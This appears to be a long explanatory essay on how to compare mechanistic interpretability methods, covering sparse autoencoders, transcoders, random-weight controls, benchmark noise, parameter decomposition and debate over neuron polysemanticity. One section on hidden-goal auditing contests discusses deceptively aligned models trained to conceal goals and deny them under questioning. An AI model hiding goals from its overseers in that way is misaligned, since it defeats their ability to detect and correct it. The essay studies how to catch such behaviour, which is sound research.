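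One experiment imitated studies of brain damage by disabling a chip's transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped only one or two games when disabled. A neuroscientist might conclude that those that stopped only Donkey Kong are "Donkey Kong transistors", but they form simple circuits, such as ones that add two digits, that aren't specific to any game. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but its results could still lead a researcher to misunderstand what those transistors do.

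Another method sorted the transistors into types by their wiring. Some types had recognisable jobs, such as storing a digital state, but the sorting did little to explain how the processor reads and carries out an instruction. More data wouldn't have helped, since the researchers already had all of it. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from disabling transistors if the chip had repeated a single operation, so the choice of behaviour may have been part of the problem. The chip is also a designed object, so a method that fails on it might still work on a trained network.

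Later researchers planted known algorithms in neural networks. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Compiled weights look different from trained ones, so *InterpBench* (2024) trained a second transformer until interchange interventions, the swaps used earlier on the XOR network, had the same effects on it as on the compiled one. The training also penalised any influence from parts outside the planned circuit. This produced more than 80 networks with realistic weights and known circuits.

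*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 of these networks to test automated explanation. One network computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An early layer marks each x, and a later attention head averages the marks. Khan and colleagues labelled 163 such components with one of five roles and a short description. They told language-model agents where each circuit was, and the agents had to work out what its parts did by observing activations, forming a hypothesis and testing it with interventions.

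The best agent chose the right role for 79 per cent of the components and the worst for 67 per cent. Since 72 of the 163 components have the same role, an agent that always gave that answer would score 44 per cent. Agents did worse on the written descriptions, where the best averaged 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, with half marks for a partly correct description. The stronger agents usually started with reasonable hypotheses but tested them badly, with incomplete plans or code that failed. This comparison of agents can't rank frameworks, because every agent had to explain the same units. The circuits also average only about two components.

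In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) compared two methods of finding features. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and gave each layer 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 could be active at a time. This restriction made the neurons much easier to interpret. They scored 0.866 on an automated measure of interpretability, compared with 0.605 for the neurons of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The direction each neuron adds to the layer's output could therefore serve as a known answer for testing the two methods.

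The researchers compared a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer's output with a transcoder, a similar network that predicts this output from the layer's input. For each true direction, they found the most similar direction in each method's learned dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The best match among 8,192 random directions in a space of this size would average about 0.24. The transcoder�scored higher across three seeds and several variants of both methods.

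The result is less surprising given that the transcoder has the same form as the layer it imitates. Both multiply the input by a set of weights, keep the 8 largest results and multiply these by a second set of weights. With the right weights, the transcoder would be a copy of the layer. Layers in ordinary language models don't have this form, so the transcoder's lead may be smaller there. Both methods also received the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. The autoencoder's score is more worrying because, even with this help, it was only 0.465, which corresponds to an angle of 62 degrees.

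Transcoders have done worse when researchers looked at circuits. An Anthropic article on Transformer Circuits Thread constructs toy cases, using absolute values and repeated data, in which transcoders stray from the real mechanism, though it argues that they can't stray very far because they have to match the model's state after every layer. Suppose that a layer takes the absolute values of three numbers and that the input (2, −1, 3) is very common. A transcoder could use three active latents for this input, one per number, or a single latent that outputs (2, 1, 3) directly. The single latent is sparser and gives exactly the right output, although the layer has no part that recognises this input.

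Cross-layer transcoders have latents that can write to several later layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a small logical network with a known answer. The transcoders could replace a circuit of several successive steps with a sum of one-step circuits that produced the same behaviour. Such an explanation leaves out the intermediate steps, so it may be wrong about what happens when someone changes one of those steps.

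Researchers can also generate activations artificially instead of taking them from a network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and added together about 20 of them to make each activation. They then trained four autoencoder designs with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3), although their reconstructions accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations.

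When some features were much more common than others, as they are in real text, all four designs scored about the same on reconstruction, each accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation. But TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the others recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe a test of this kind as a lower bound. Their synthetic features are more realistic, with correlations and hierarchies, but each is still a direction, so the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction. An autoencoder that fails this test is unlikely to work on a real language model, but one that passes might still fail there if real models store information differently. Because the data assume linearity, they are suitable for comparing autoencoders with each other but not with a framework in which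 networks are not made of directions.

### Controls where a method should find nothing

Real language models have no known correct interpretation to check a method against, but researchers can remove what a model has learned and see whether the method's results change. They found weaknesses in some saliency maps and probes this way. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did the same with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. As a further control, they ran the trained model but gave it a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent meaning.

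They used automated interpretability to score 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description of it. A language model then uses the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts are the ones that activate the latent. If the description is useless, the judgements are no better than chance.

For the largest model, the scores with trained and random weights overlapped, while the additional control's scores stayed close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was larger in the smallest Pythia model, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap in a one-layer model. A check that works on a small model may therefore fail on a large one.

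Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure comes at least partly from the text. Even a random network produces a characteristic activation when a rare word such as "serendipitous" appears. A latent that responds to this word is easy to describe, even though training the network had nothing to do with it. The autoencoder is right in one sense, because the random network does pass on information about the word, but it would be a mistake to present the latent as something the network learned.

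The autoencoders did reveal a difference between the trained and random models that the standard score didn't capture. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random models, they kept responding to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing models in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They argue that a high average score isn't evidence that autoencoders find something real in language models, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing real.

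A researcher can also randomise the method instead of the model. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while preventing parts of the autoencoders from learning. In the strictest version, the dictionary directions stayed fixed at their random starting values. In a looser version, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

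The looser version nearly matched normal autoencoders. With one common design, it scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. With another, its reconstruction accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 per cent. It also did as well as normal autoencoders, or better, on a test of editing facts, in which researchers change latents so that a model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

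However, the looser version isn't really random, because it leaves plenty of room to learn. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to that point. The autoencoders with fixed directions are a better control, and most of their scores were clearly lower. They accounted for 58 per cent of the variation and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the normal version. So these two measures do detect learning, though random directions score higher than one might expect.

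Probing with a single latent gave the most damaging result. Researchers pick the latent that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measure how accurately it classifies new ones. In one comparison, the autoencoder with fixed random directions and the normal one both reached an accuracy of 0.70. The Gemma dictionaries had 73,728 latents, so many that some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They didn't run the same controls on transcoders, so we don't know whether transcoders would pass.

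### Simple baselines on practical tasks

A method that beats a random version of itself has learned something, but an engineer also wants to know whether it beats the simplest alternative. Suppose she needs a monitor that detects when the hiring model is processing an applicant's gender. She could train a sparse autoencoder, look for a gender latent and watch its activation. Or she could train a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's original activations, on a thousand labelled applications. If the probe works better, she has no reason to use the autoencoder for this job, even if its latents are genuine.

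Autoencoders have done badly in comparisons of this kind. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) lists 2025 work by Kantamneni and colleagues among the studies that cast doubt on autoencoders by comparing them with methods that learn from labelled examples. Korznikov and colleagues mention two other 2025 studies, by Wu and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, in which autoencoders underperformed on practical applications. The study by Smith and colleagues came from Google DeepMind, where the team gave autoencoder research lower priority after such results.

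That was a decision about how to spend researchers' time. A less accurate monitor can still describe something real, so it doesn't follow that autoencoder latents are false. A probe's success doesn't confirm a rival theory of how networks work either, because a probe needs labels and doesn't divide up the rest of the activation.

These comparisons also use tasks in which somebody has already named the concept. The probe learns from a thousand labelled applications, while the autoencoder has to find its latents without any labels for gender. If the engineer hadn't thought of gender, she couldn't have labelled the applications or trained the probe, but she could still have read through a list of latents and noticed one that responds to men's and women's clubs. Google DeepMind's team found autoencoders useful in this way.

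Discovery needs its own test. For example, researchers could train ten hiring models, each with a different bias, and give investigators two hours per model. They would count how many biases the investigators found and how many false alarms they raised. Instead of a probe, the simple baseline might be a person or a language model that reads a sample of each hiring model's decisions. An autoencoder that loses to a probe on detection could do better or worse than this baseline at discovery.

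Even a well-chosen task can give an unreliable score. Chanin audited the measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. For one measure, researchers train a classifier on deliberately biased data, such as a sample in which every doctor is a man, then remove the latents associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. For another, they train a classifier for each of several professions, remove the latents that matter most to one classifier, and check that the others still work.

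Chanin first ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. The professions test with 50 latents removed had an average score of 0.094, and single runs of two autoencoders would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. Single-latent probing on a larger collection of 113 datasets, based on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, was far more stable, with an average score of 0.763 and a required difference of only 0.004.

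Chanin then tracked the scores during training. With 500 latents removed, the bias and profession scores both fell as the autoencoders trained, so anyone relying on them would choose an untrained autoencoder. In another experiment, he trained four variants of one design from three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures differed reliably between variants, beyond the noise, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, the best variant was different for each seed.

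Scores on these tests are more informative when the methods being compared are very different. The measures tended to give similar rankings of very different autoencoders, with an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the four similar variants. A funder therefore has more reason to be sceptical of a paper that reports a small improvement to an existing autoencoder than of one that reports a large difference between methods, provided that both used a sound measure.

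### Contests to find something hidden

Researchers can test rival frameworks by holding a contest to find a goal hidden in a model, a task Google DeepMind gives as an example of a proxy task. One team trains the model to have the goal. The other teams know that something may be wrong with the model, but not what, and they report what they find. The contest is unusually fair because the correct answer is set by how the model was trained, whether the basic units of a network are neurons, features or weights.

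The result still depends on what each team has access to. If the winners had an autoencoder and the training data, and the losers could only talk to the model, the training data might explain the whole difference. A better design adds one kind of access at a time:

| Team | What it can use | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| A | Conversations with the model | How far questioning alone gets |
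| B | Conversations and activations, with simple tools such as probes | Compared with A, the value of looking inside |
| C | The same as B, plus a sparse autoencoder | Compared with B, the value of the autoencoder |
| D | The same as B, plus a parameter decomposition | Compared with C, which of the two frameworks helps more |

Differences in skill can be just as misleading, so several teams should work under each condition, or the same people should work under different conditions on different models. If every team looked for the same hidden goal, a framework that happened to suit that goal would also win, however many teams took part.

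In a part of their experiment that resembled a small contest, Khan and colleagues gave the agents a circuit and five input-output examples without telling them what the network was for. The agents had to explain each part and say what the whole network computed.

| Agent's language model | Right role for a component | Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | Right task for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
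| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The first three agents did better at naming the task than at describing how the network performs it, possibly because the examples reveal the task. If the input 3, 1, 2 produces the output 1, 2, 3, an agent can guess, without looking at any activations, that the network sorts numbers. Testing an agent that, like team A in the contest, received only the examples would show how much of the 83 per cent came from looking inside the network.

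Agents can also remember an answer instead of finding it. Khan and colleagues left out two networks built around a famous circuit because the language models might have read about it. They accepted this risk in a separate test on Llama-3-8B, a normally trained model in which other researchers had already described a circuit for adding three numbers. The agent based on Claude explained 8 of 10 components correctly, and the one based on GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right. An explanation counted as correct if it agreed with the earlier one, which could itself be wrong.

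The choice of hidden property can decide which team wins. If a model recommends the same product in every conversation, team A will notice within minutes. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety measures are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want in order to hide different goals. If the organisers train a model to deny its goal under questioning, examining its internals is more likely to help. Organisers should therefore include both easy and well-concealed properties and report how often questioning alone was enough.

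### How the rules can favour one side

Many comparisons count the parts an explanation needs, so researchers must decide what counts as one part. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares a parameter decomposition with two kinds of transcoder. The researchers replaced four layers of a language model with each method's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. For a given number of active parts, the parameter decomposition worsened predictions less than the transcoders did.

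But an active part is a piece of the weights in one method and a latent in the other. An explanation with 20 active pieces isn't simpler than one with 30 active latents if each piece contains many more numbers. The paper notes this difference and compares the methods under three definitions of sparsity. The parameter decomposition did better under all three, which is stronger evidence than if it had done better only under the definition that suited it best. A test that measured only similarity to known activation directions, like the one on the children's story model, would have been much less fair to a method that looks for pieces of weights.

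Researchers also tend to spend more effort on their own method. Suppose that random variation in a score has a standard deviation of 0.02. If they try 20 equally good versions of their own method, report the best, and run a rival method only once, their method will score about 0.037 higher through luck alone. Using identical settings for both methods can also be unfair, because a learning rate that suits one may be far too high for the other. It is fairer to give each method the same budget for finding good settings, and to measure the final score on data nobody used in the search.

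### From a test result to a mechanism

Winning a test doesn't establish everything a framework's supporters may want to claim. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out five principles for inferring a mechanism from an observation, plus a preliminary one about measurement. The principles come from the history of neuroscience, where researchers took several decades to learn the same distinctions. The table applies them to a claim that the hiring model handles gender through one latent.

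| Principle | Question about the latent | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary: inference depends on measurement | Would another procedure give the same result? | Repeat the intervention with a different replacement value |
| 1. Treat the object of explanation as a hypothesis | Is a single latent the right thing to look at? | Remove it and check whether a probe can still find gender in the rest of the layer |
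| 2. Separate information that is present from information in use | Does the model use this latent? | Change it and see whether the recommendation changes |
| 3. Separate having an effect from having a particular role | What does the latent do? | Predict which later activations should change and which shouldn't |
| 4. Separate the roles of parts from their organisation | How does it work with other parts? | Change several parts, first separately and then together |
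| 5. Look for what stays the same | Is the latent specific to this run? | Repeat the analysis with another seed and another model |

A linear probe that finds gender in the activations doesn't satisfy the second principle. Hu and colleagues cite human vision research in which scientists could read an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised the object.

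The third principle is easier to miss because it applies to experiments that already involve interventions. Zebra finches stop singing when researchers suddenly silence a particular brain region, but they recover their song a while after the same region is permanently destroyed. Sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits, so its effect doesn't show what the region itself contributes. Language models also compensate for missing parts, by different amounts on different inputs. A drop in performance after removing a part is therefore a weak reason to prefer one framework's account of that part to another's.

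For the fourth principle, Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. Neurons on both sides of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to normal, but when they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. Either side could therefore keep the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing one side at a time would never have revealed this, and a test that removes one latent at a time would miss the same kind of backup in a model.

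Hu and colleagues don't expect a single study to cover all of these questions or address them in a fixed order. They also don't test whether researchers who follow the principles reach better conclusions. But a reviewer can use the list to notice when two frameworks are supported by different kinds of evidence. If experiments show that one framework's units affect the output, but only that a probe can read the other's units, the first has met a harder standard, even if the second has the higher score.

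### A checklist for a fair comparison

Before accepting that one framework has beaten another, a reviewer can check whether the researchers did the following:

1. They named a behaviour that both frameworks try to explain and a result on which the two would disagree.
2. They scored something that neither framework defines, such as the model's output after an intervention or a fact about its training.
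3. They tried both on a system with a known answer, and that system doesn't have the form that one of the frameworks assumes.
4. They ran both on a network with random weights, and they also ran a version of each method that couldn't learn.
5. They included the cheapest method that could do the job and gave it the same data and access.
6. They tested tools for detection on concepts that they had named in advance, and tools for discovery on properties that the investigators didn't know about.
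7. They gave every method the same budget for tuning and reported how many versions they tried.
8. They repeated the test with several seeds and on several models, and treated any difference smaller than the variation between runs as a tie.
9. They wrote down before the test which result would count against their own framework.

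## A worked case: neurons, features or weights as the unit of explanation

A reviewer could apply these steps today to a dispute about the basic unit of explanation. Since 2022, most researchers in mechanistic interpretability have explained language models in terms of features, which they look for with sparse autoencoders. Lee Sharkey and his collaborators want to use pieces of the weights instead. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who helped make polysemantic neurons famous, argued that the field had given up on single neurons for bad reasons. Sharkey and Cammarata both work at Goodfire, an AI startup.

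### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey lists his reasons for looking beyond autoencoders. The first is that "feature" has no definition, which he has come to see as the source of many of the other problems. Suppose an autoencoder trained on the hiring model has a latent that becomes active on women's chess clubs. The feature behind it might be women's clubs, chess, or anything that lowers an applicant's chances. Even with more examples, researchers can't say which answer is right until they define what a feature is.

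Larger dictionaries also tend to replace one latent with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. A latent for women's organisations might split into latents for women's colleges, sports clubs and professional associations. Small dictionaries miss some features, but the latents in large ones aren't basic units, because researchers can often break them down further. For example, a latent for "women's chess club" might break down into a part about women and a part about chess.

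Feature absorption is a more dangerous relative of splitting. Suppose the hiring model adds the direction (1, 0) to its activation for any women's organisation, and also adds (0, 1) if the organisation is a women's chess club. An application that mentions such a club then produces the activation (1, 1). Two dictionaries can rebuild it perfectly:

| Directions in the dictionary | Strengths for a women's chess club | Sum of strengths |
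|---|---|---|
| Women's organisation (1, 0) and chess club detail (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Women's organisation (1, 0) and women's chess club (0.71, 0.71) | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The sparsity penalty favours the lower sum, so training pushes towards the dictionary in which the "women's organisation" latent doesn't activate on the chess club, even though the club is a women's organisation. A monitor built on that latent would correctly flag women's colleges but miss the chess club. Sharkey takes splitting and absorption as signs that sparsity isn't really what researchers want a decomposition to optimise.

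Autoencoders also don't explain why features are arranged as they are. A model might place the seven days of the week in order around a circle. A dictionary could list a direction for each day, but it wouldn't explain why Monday's direction lies next to Tuesday's. It is also unclear whether the days are seven features or a single two-dimensional one, and researchers have no general way of telling where a multidimensional feature ends.

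Features spread over several layers cause similar trouble. If one layer of the hiring model contributes half of its information about gender and a later layer contributes the rest, an autoencoder trained on either layer's contribution captures only half. Researchers have proposed solutions for layers and for attention heads, but Sharkey complains that they don't fit together or that they leave the other anomalies unresolved. The last item on his list is mixed results on practical tasks.

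Some of the autoencoder's faults were easier to deal with. For example, the sparsity penalty makes the latents' strengths too low, which researchers call shrinkage. If a feature's true strength is 1 and λ is 0.2, training minimizes (1 − f)² + 0.2f, where f is the latent's strength, and the minimum is at f = 0.9. Researchers soon proposed several changes to correct this. Kuhn expected normal science to solve puzzles like this, so a reviewer shouldn't count shrinkage against the framework. The missing definition is harder to dismiss because a better autoencoder wouldn't supply one.

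### How parameter decomposition works

Parameter decomposition is based on the idea that a network doesn't need all of its mechanisms for every input. If one mechanism stores the fact that the sky is blue, a researcher should be able to remove it without changing what the model writes about tax law. The method therefore searches the weights for components that do separate jobs.

The weights of a layer form a grid of numbers, or matrix. Let diag(2, 3) stand for the matrix that multiplies the first input by 2 and the second by 3. It is the sum of two components:

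diag(2, 3) = diag(2, 0) + diag(0, 3)

On the input (1, 0), the whole matrix produces (2, 0). Removing diag(0, 3) doesn't change this output, because diag(0, 3) contributes only zeros. Likewise, removing diag(2, 0) doesn't change the output on the input (0, 1).

Infinitely many other sets of matrices add up to diag(2, 3), so the method needs conditions that rule most of them out. In Filan's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, an interview about a 2025 paper by Dan Braun and colleagues, Sharkey gives three. The components must add up to the original weights. As few as possible should be necessary on any one input. Each should be simple, which Braun and colleagues measure by rank, the number of independent directions a matrix can produce in its output. For example, diag(2, 0) has rank 1 and diag(2, 3) has rank 2.

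In the table below, A turns an input (x, y) into (x + y, 1.5x + 1.5y), and B turns it into (x − y, 1.5y − 1.5x).

| Components | Do they add up to diag(2, 3)? | How many does the input (1, 0) need? | Rank of each | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 0) and diag(0, 3) | Yes | 1 | 1 | None |
| diag(2, 3) alone | Yes | 1 | 2 | Too complex, since nothing has been split |
| diag(1, 0), diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 3) | Yes | 2 | 1 | One job split between two components |
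| A and B | Yes | 2 | 1 | Both components do part of every job |
| diag(2, 0) and diag(0, 2) | No | 1 | 1 | Wrong output on the input (0, 1) |

Which decomposition of the weights is better depends on the data. If the network only receives the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), A alone is enough for one and B alone for the other, but both inputs need diag(2, 0) and diag(0, 3) together. A and B would then be the better decomposition. A researcher who decomposes the hiring model using news articles may therefore get components that don't suit job applications.

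Each training step in the 2025 method runs the network twice. The first run uses the sum of all the components, and gradients then estimate how much each component contributed to the output. The second run uses only the components with the largest contributions. Training adjusts the components to make the second run's output match the original network's, while keeping their sum correct and their ranks low.

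Filan asked why the method counts components per input rather than in total. Suppose one input uses components 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6. Each input uses only three, but if both rely on the same parts of the network, the same three components would have been enough for both. Sharkey and Filan settled on the answer that training pulls every component towards the parts the network uses, so the duplicates should merge. Filan pointed out that this seems to assume a correct decomposition exists. Sharkey was undecided, but thought the best decomposition might simply be the shortest and simplest explanation available. If so, the doubts about treating short explanations as true ones apply here too.

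Sharkey argues that the method would in theory resolve most of the anomalies. It defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. On this view, the weekdays lie on a circle because some later mechanism, perhaps one that works out which day comes three days after Monday, depends on that arrangement. A component can include weights from several layers, so features spread over layers need no special treatment. Feature splitting should also be limited because the components must divide up a fixed set of weights, whereas researchers can always enlarge a dictionary of latents.

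The first evidence came from small networks. The 2025 work included the toy model of superposition, where researchers know what the network stores because they designed the task. In June 2025 Sharkey wrote that the methods weren't yet scalable or robust enough to show that they resolved the anomalies in practice. By 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* had decomposed four layers of a language model, changing its predictions less than transcoders did. That answers much of the worry about scale. But preserving a model's predictions doesn't show that absorption has gone away or that anyone can now explain the weekday circle, so those claims need separate tests.

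### Objections to parameter decomposition

In a comment on Sharkey's post, Adam Shai thought that parameter decomposition sounded like the existing approach with activations replaced by parameters. To make the point, he rewrote part of the post as an argument for a supposedly new paradigm called "Activation Decomposition". He also suspected that people use words like "feature" loosely. People who call features fundamental often mean representations that matter to the network's mechanisms, which is closer to Sharkey's position than it looks.

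Sharkey replied that he had never called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, or even a new wave. He agreed that it keeps most of the existing ideas, since he and his colleagues designed it to solve problems with those ideas. He still thinks it differs in important ways and will probably reduce confusion about what a feature or a circuit is. When Filan called the method almost a sparse autoencoder for the network, Sharkey agreed, saying that both describe a network with as few objects as possible. He thinks they differ because weights are closer to the computation itself, while activations are its results.

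Shai is right that this is a small change by Kuhn's standards. The goal is still to break a network into a few understandable parts, and a proposal doesn't need to be a new paradigm to deserve funding. But requiring the components to add up to the original weights is a real difference. Activations change with every input, so a dictionary of latents has no fixed total to match.

Sharkey wrote that nothing can be missing from a decomposition that adds up to the whole network, and that at worst some components won't be as small or simple as they could be. Another commenter doubted that this requirement achieves as much as Sharkey hopes, because researchers might extract many components they can explain and be left with a big one they can't.

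Suppose a decomposition has 100 components, and researchers can explain 99 of them. They could report that they understand 99 per cent of the components even if every input needs the last one and it does most of the computation. Sharkey concedes in his post that such a leftover is possible, though his wording makes it sound milder. A reviewer can check how serious it is by asking the researchers to run the network with only the 99 explained components. If performance collapses, the explanation is badly incomplete.

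Another comment raised the problem of weights that two mechanisms share. Suppose two unrelated mechanisms use the same weight of 2 on different inputs, and each needs its full value. The two components can't both have a 2 there, because they would add up to 4, unless a third component cancels the excess. If many weights are shared, the components may have to merge, in the worst case back into the original network. How often this happens in trained language models is an empirical question, and it matters more to the method's future than whether the method is called a paradigm.

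### The argument that neurons are already readable

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026 as a working hypothesis, Cammarata called the main evidence for superposition a misreading. He had co-written the 2020 paper that presented the cat-and-car neuron as a mixture of unrelated things. He went back to the same images, looked for a single thing they might have in common, and decided that the neuron detects V shapes.

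A cat's face and the front of a car both have a pointed outline. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Cammarata says that the same network, InceptionV1, has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose or outline shared by several kinds of object.

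The flames are better evidence than the cats and cars, because nobody would have predicted them from the old description. But a broad enough phrase can connect almost any two things after the fact. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share. The revised claim leaves open how much of the response the shape explains. To test this, an experimenter could show the network a plain V, a cat with a digitally rounded face and a car photographed from the side. If the neuron responds strongly to the rounded cat, it detects something about cats besides the outline.

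Cammarata also withdraws another of his own examples. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, and they interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in a combination that later neurons would recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This challenges superposition more seriously than the V shape does, because storing a feature serves no purpose if nothing later retrieves it.

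He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first learns one function during training and then develops related ones. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, by contrast, a neuron's meanings need not be related.

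Even if an engineer knows how a neuron got its several meanings, she can't tell from its activity alone which one applies. When the "iy" neuron is active, for example, the text might contain those letters or a phrase about home repairs. But the history does give her a reason to expect the neuron's other meanings to be related, and so a way to search for them.

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from image models he trained himself. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He kept the size and training data the same but made changes to the architecture that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons then became easy to interpret.

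Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition results from a shortage of neurons, single neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things. He found coarser categories instead, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. Conflicting predictions like these make a comparison worthwhile. The experiment should be repeated with graders who don't know which network a neuron came from, because people who expect related meanings will see them more easily.

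Even if superposition is the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, neurons may not be the right unit. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, the features' directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. For example, two neurons might store one feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) and another in (0.71, −0.71). The network has as many neurons as features, and the features don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features. Cammarata therefore needs direct evidence that each neuron has a single function, and for language models he offers audits.

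### What the percentages measure

| Date | Model | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons that OpenAI's automated method could explain, by its most generous measure | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the 2026 figure for GPT-2 XL comes from a random sample of 500 of the model's 307,200 neurons. How the graders decided matters much more than sampling error, which would move the result by only about 4 percentage points in either direction.

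For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, Cammarata estimates that another 7 per cent or so of the poles have two related jobs and that about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He calls these audits preliminary. He also mentions a figure closer to 97 per cent for neurons that, judged by their strong activations, aren't arbitrary mixtures, but says it comes from relatively small samples. He and his collaborators made the estimates (for GPT-2 XL, he worked with modern AI tools), so the graders were not independent of the hypothesis.

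These audits have no fixed definition of "one main job". Cammarata says the share depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Someone who looks only at strong activations will call it a Titanic neuron, while someone who includes the weaker ones may count two or three jobs. Cammarata considers a single score unimportant, but included one because early readers of the essay felt lost without it.

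Counting poles instead of neurons also changes the result. A neuron in a recent language model multiplies two weighted sums, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each extreme is called a pole. Suppose a neuron has two unrelated meanings, responding to chess at one pole and to French cooking at the other. If every neuron were like this, all of the poles would pass a test for having a single meaning, but none of the neurons would.

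The figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent therefore don't show a rise in interpretability, because they come from different models and measure different units. The blogger thezvi, who thinks the essay is good work, makes the same complaint about how people shared the figures. Even the two results for GPT-2 XL come from different tests. An automated method can fail to explain a neuron with one clear function because it produced a poor description, and a grader can accept a neuron as having one main meaning even when no short description predicts its activations well.

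Researchers could check how much of the change is real by scoring today's descriptions of the same 500 neurons with the 2023 measure. Any improvement would then come from better descriptions, not a more lenient test. They could also apply the new standard to the old descriptions. Bricken and colleagues' 2023 figures, which Cammarata also cites, need the same caution. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, but they used yet another rubric and a small model with a single layer.

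### The critics

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the essay interesting but, as quoted by IBTimes UK, "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. This objection to the audits is fair, because their result depends heavily on the threshold. It is weaker for the image models, where the same person judged the last layer before and after the change in architecture and saw a very large difference.

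Nanda also worries that people may understand some of what a neuron does without ever getting a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives a deliberately silly example, in which a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The number of combinations is a real difficulty, since GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and therefore about 47 billion pairs. A perfect label for every neuron would leave all the pairs unexamined, and plans might involve hundreds of neurons.

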